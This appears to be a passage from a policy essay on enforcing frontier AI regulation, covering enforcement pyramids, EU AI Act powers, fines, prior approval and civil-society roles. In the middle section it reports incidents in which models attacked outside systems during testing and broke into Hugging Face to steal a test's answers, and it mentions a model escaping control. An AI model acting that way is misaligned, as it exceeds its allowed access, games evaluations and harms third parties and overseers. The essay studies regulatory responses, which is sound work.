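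Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the state to empower only groups that were democratically run, and few AI safety nonprofits are. But a government that left out the others would lose most of the people who understand the danger. It would do better to offer two seats, one to a union or another body whose members can vote, and one to a specialist group that publishes its donors and has to reapply every few years. The union may worry about its members' jobs and the specialists about their next grant, but a developer would have to win over both.

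## Escalation when harm may be fast or irreversible

Even a group that developers cannot win over will achieve little if nobody punishes the breaches it exposes. Researchers who listed America's overdue drug trials found thousands of breaches, but the regulator fined nobody. A right to sue would have helped them, but a judge can impose only the penalties that the law provides. Tripartism therefore needs an enforcement pyramid topped by severe penalties that developers believe will be used.

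The top of the enforcement pyramid matters even for firms willing to comply. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if they believed the government would punish the cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite cite this estimate, and it seems to fit frontier AI. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it expected less careful rivals to carry on.

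### The levels that exist

The European Union has more levels in its enforcement pyramid than the American states do. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a sequence in which the AI Office can demand information, then evaluate the model, then order changes, and the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply.

| Level | Legal source | Most it can cost the developer | Use by December 2026 |
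|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | None needed | Customers, staff and reputation | Frequent |
| Talks with the regulator | The AI Office's practice under the EU AI Act | Nothing directly | Regular since August 2025 |
| Formal request for information | AI Act, Article 91 | A fine for refusing or misleading | First sent in August 2026 |
| Evaluation by the regulator | AI Act, Article 92 | A fine for refusing access, including to source code | None known |
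| State penalty | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, in New York | None known |
| EU fine | AI Act, Article 101 | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None known |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | AI Act, Article 93 | The EU market for that model | None known |
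| Licence to train or release a model | None in the EU or the United States | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The European Commission has begun to climb this pyramid. It started with talks, which it calls a "first tool of choice". Foo reported on 31 July that officials were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside systems (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). This is the kind of escalation Ayres and Braithwaite intended, and legal power made it possible. Before its new powers began in August, the Commission could only press Anthropic for access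 to its Mythos model. A spokesman told IAPP that once they began, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it.

The next steps are less certain. Constantin reports that lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers testing, and both companies' models were being tested when they attacked. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking, according to The Next Web. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have no power to punish the incidents it is investigating. A recall cannot stop a developer from using a model internally or retrieve a model that people have already downloaded.

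The American penalties are small. California's main duties apply only to developers that earn over $500 million a year, so one violation can cost a developer at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. Europe's maximum is far higher, and Christoph calculates that it would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. But large fines take time. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under its law on online platforms in December 2023, and fined it €120 million two years later. For AI, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Some investigative steps would restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years, during which a frontier developer might release dozens of models.

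A firm can also gain from negotiating even when it expects to comply in the end, because negotiating puts off the cost of compliance and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite accept this argument, which they take from Langbein and Kerwin, and propose raising the penalty the longer the firm resists. Daily fines would do this. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that a US Senate bill would create an AI Safety Board with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The maximum for one violation would be about $91 million a year, which might persuade a small developer to comply but probably not one that was about to overtake its rivals.

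Regulators can move faster when they order a company to stop. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and other safeguards. The order concerned privacy rather than catastrophic risk, but a single national regulator quickly got a frontier developer to make changes by keeping its product off the market.

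### Whether regulators escalate in practice

A regulator with a full enforcement pyramid may still not use it. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured how businesses thought an agency had reacted to them at each stage of an investigation. They tested two versions of responsive regulation, tit-for-tat and a restorative version in which the agency treats the firm with respect and tries to get it to put things right.

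Nielsen and Parker found little evidence that tit-for-tat happened. Where it did, they found slight evidence that it improved firms' behaviour and none that it improved their attitudes. They found clearer evidence that restorative treatment improved attitudes, but none that it improved behaviour. Because the study measured perceptions, it could have missed escalation that a firm did not notice. A separate study by Parker and Nielsen looked at Australia's competition regulator, the successor to the Trade Practices Commission. Businesses that saw the regulator as both strong and fair had better attitudes and managed compliance better, but only a minority saw it as responsive.

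The theory has modest support where regulators apply it, but they seldom seem to apply it. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) gives several reasons. An agency may lack the money or legal powers to escalate, or fear the political consequences. It may not want to start escalating until it has enough evidence for the highest level. Several regulators may send a firm conflicting messages, and a frontier developer already deals with the AI Office, state attorneys general and the White House. Competition often influences a company far more than its regulator does.

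A third party could help with some of these problems by supplying evidence and making inaction politically damaging. But Baldwin and Black also cite critics who doubt that tripartism would work. These critics expect disputes over whom the groups represent, and fear that groups with legal powers would become "shadow regulators" or bring the process to a standstill. A standstill that would be a nuisance when setting a fishing quota could be disastrous if a model were already attacking other companies' computers.

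Baldwin and Black also raise an objection, taken from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, that a firm's attitude can count for more than the harm it did. This is a serious concern for AI, because a developer can be polite, open and apologetic after an accident it should never have risked.

Ayres and Braithwaite's most important point for frontier AI is that a regulator may have to go straight to the higher levels of enforcement when a risk is potentially catastrophic. In their example, a firm that kept breaking the rules would have broken them five times by the time the regulator closed its plant. If each breach carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, five breaches would carry a chance of about 5 per cent. If six developers did the same, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 26 per cent. Few breaches are that dangerous, and a late report does not justify a recall. So the regulator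 needs to choose its starting level by the harm a breach could do, then move to a lower level if the developer cooperates.

### When there may be no next round

In the simplified game, tit-for-tat works only if δ, the weight the firm gives to the next round, is above 2/3. This weight can't be higher than the chance that there will be a next round, so a developer that puts the chance at 60 per cent does better by breaking the rules every other time.

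A developer might have several reasons to doubt that there will be another round. It might think that the first company to build a far more capable model will become too powerful to regulate, or too valuable for its government to punish. If it expects a rival to win, it may see no future reward for complying now. It might also think that a model could escape everyone's control. These beliefs affect managers' decisions even if they are wrong.

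Irreversible harm is a separate problem. A company whose model contributed to a pandemic might survive to be punished, and that prospect might deter it. But if deterrence failed, punishing the company would not bring back the people who died.

When future rounds are uncertain, a regulator can compensate by punishing a breach in the same round. In the simplified game, a firm gains an extra 2 by breaking the rules under a lenient regulator. The table shows how much of that gain an immediate sanction would have to remove to make complying at least as attractive, assuming the firm doesn't value money less merely because it arrives later.

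| Chance of another round | Share of the extra gain to remove at once |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 75 per cent |
| None | All of it |

Just below the threshold, then, a small but immediate fine is enough. These figures assume that the regulator catches every breach in time. If it catches only one in five, the fine has to be five times as large. If early information from a public interest group helps it catch one in two, the fine has to be only twice the original amount.

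No fine would deter a developer that expected a breach to put it permanently ahead of everyone else. Ayres and Braithwaite say that when an offence is too lucrative for any threat to deter, the regulator has to make the offence impossible, for example by revoking the firm's licence. Frontier developers in Europe and America have no such licence for a regulator to revoke.

Races between developers make this worse. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, having more teams, or more hostility between them, can raise the risk of disaster. Better information can too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to skip precautions. Since tripartism relies on sharing information, this is a good reason for civil society groups to publish what they learn about a developer's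 safeguards, but not about how capable its next model is.

### Approval before training or release

A regulator that must approve a model in advance does not depend on a next round, because it acts before the developer can do harm. Drug regulation works this way. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, kept asking for better evidence that the drug was safe. While she waited, doctors in Germany and Australia connected it with severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, where it was not on sale at the time.

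Delay can also lead to deaths. In the late 1980s the FDA typically took more than two years to review a new drug. A 1992 law let it charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines, and the target for an ordinary review is now about ten months. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews under this law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs which later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. Regulators working to deadlines for AI reviews would need enough staff to meet them.

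Many frontier models would be replaced before a ten-month review ended. Suppose instead that only major new models needed approval, and that each review took sixty days. If a new model were worth $100 million a day more to society than the one it replaced, the delay would cost $6 billion. The review would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points. Nobody knows the real figures. METR found that the risk was low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough, so the case for requiring approval was probably weaker then than it will be for more capable models.

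*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) suggested licensing the release of frontier models, and possibly their development. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all contributors endorsed every claim. China already requires companies to register generative AI services, and often to pass a security assessment, before offering them to the public. Chinese companies still release models often, so prior approval need not halt an industry. But the Chinese checks focus heavily on political content, and independent groups have no part in the decision.

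Approval before training would cover dangers that approval before release would miss, such as theft of the model, internal use and attacks during tests. The regulator would have no model to test yet, but it could check the developer's security and its plans for stopping training. Waiting for approval would leave expensive computers idle, and a developer in another country might use the time to catch up.

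Public interest groups could take part in either kind of approval. They might get the test results at the start of a sixty-day review and have three weeks to respond, with the regulator required to answer in writing. Patients hoping for new treatments might argue for a quick release while a safety group argued for more tests. It is harder to decide whether a lawsuit should delay the release. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never sold power commercially, because the county government, backed by many residents, refused to take part in an evacuation plan. Their worry was reasonable, but settling it before construction would have been much cheaper. A lawsuit should probably delay an AI release only if a judge finds a serious risk of irreversible harm.

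### Warning instead of waiting

The alternative is to let developers release models without approval and rely on groups to spot trouble early. This causes no delay unless somebody raises an alarm. The AI Office has opened some of the channels this would need. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for businesses that build on a model to report problems.

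The AI Act's advisory forum has also begun work, after the delay that campaigners complained about. At its second meeting, on 16 November, it elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of two co-chairs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement. The forum gives civil society a regular chance to ask why a case has stalled, but not a seat in the talks with OpenAI or Anthropic. It also might not see the evidence. Rijo reports that under the draft rules, even the companies under investigation would see the case file only through outside advisers. The Commission could let a civil society group's lawyers see it on the same terms.

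A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it quickly. A law could let an accredited group or evaluator trigger a 72-hour halt, which the regulator would then have to extend or lift. Ten false alarms in a year would delay a developer by thirty days in total, half the delay that a sixty-day review would add to every major model. A group that kept raising false alarms could lose its accreditation. The regulator would need staff who could judge an alarm within three days. Christoph describes the European unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that it should have at least 160 staff by 2030.

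Early warning fails when harm occurs before anyone can stop it, or when nobody outside the company can see the problem. It would therefore make sense to require approval for steps that a developer can't reverse, such as publishing a very capable model for anyone to download, and to rely on warnings for frequent, reversible updates.

### A regulator that is also a customer

Both approaches depend on a government being willing to refuse a developer, but the same government may be buying that developer's models and hoping the developer beats foreign rivals. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A department that relies on a model for its own work has a reason to oppose another agency withdrawing it.

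In principle a government could use its buying power to promote safety, since it can stop buying from a careless developer without a trial. In the clearest recent example of a government using this power, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026 after the company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. Whoever was right about the contract, the government imposed a severe sanction on a developer for keeping restrictions rather than for breaking safety rules.

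Separating the promotion of a technology from its regulation can help. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress gave safety regulation to a new agency. An independent AI regulator would be freer to make decisions the military opposes, although a president who wanted to win an AI race could still choose its leaders. A civil society group with its own right to sue would help most in that case, because it could act without permission from any part of the government.

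National security is the main obstacle to such a lawsuit. In 1981 the US Supreme Court refused a Catholic peace group's request to make the Navy publish a study of the dangers of storing nuclear weapons near Honolulu. The Navy could neither confirm nor deny that it would store any there, so the Court held that nobody could establish in court whether the Navy had obeyed the law. A developer whose models the military used might benefit from the same secrecy. Giving a few representatives security clearance would help only partly, since the government decides who gets one. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

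### Developers that can go elsewhere

A frontier developer cannot easily move its data centres and staff, but it can still benefit from threatening to. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California while the state's attorney general was examining the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The AI Act avoids part of this problem because it covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

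A developer can still keep its product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. This option gives the Commission a reason to be cautious, because European businesses would complain about losing a good model. It also limits what a recall could achieve, because a pandemic started with the help of a model sold only in America would still reach Europe.

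The developers' home government may also retaliate. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the fine on X, the United States imposed visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and the other four ran groups that campaign against online hate or disinformation. A European AI safety group that helped bring a case against an American developer could face similar treatment.

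In some respects, civil society groups can work across borders more easily than regulators can. A group in California could tell a sister organisation in Brussels what to ask the AI Office to look for, as long as the information was not confidential. Unions and campaigners can also complain about a multinational company through the contact points that governments maintain under the OECD's guidelines for responsible business. These offices can mediate and publish their conclusions, but they cannot fine a company or stop a product. Uuk reports that officials in Brussels hope for a global deal on AI now that the American midterm elections are over. Without one, a European group that wanted an American developer to stop training a model would have to persuade the American government, which has no duty to listen to it.
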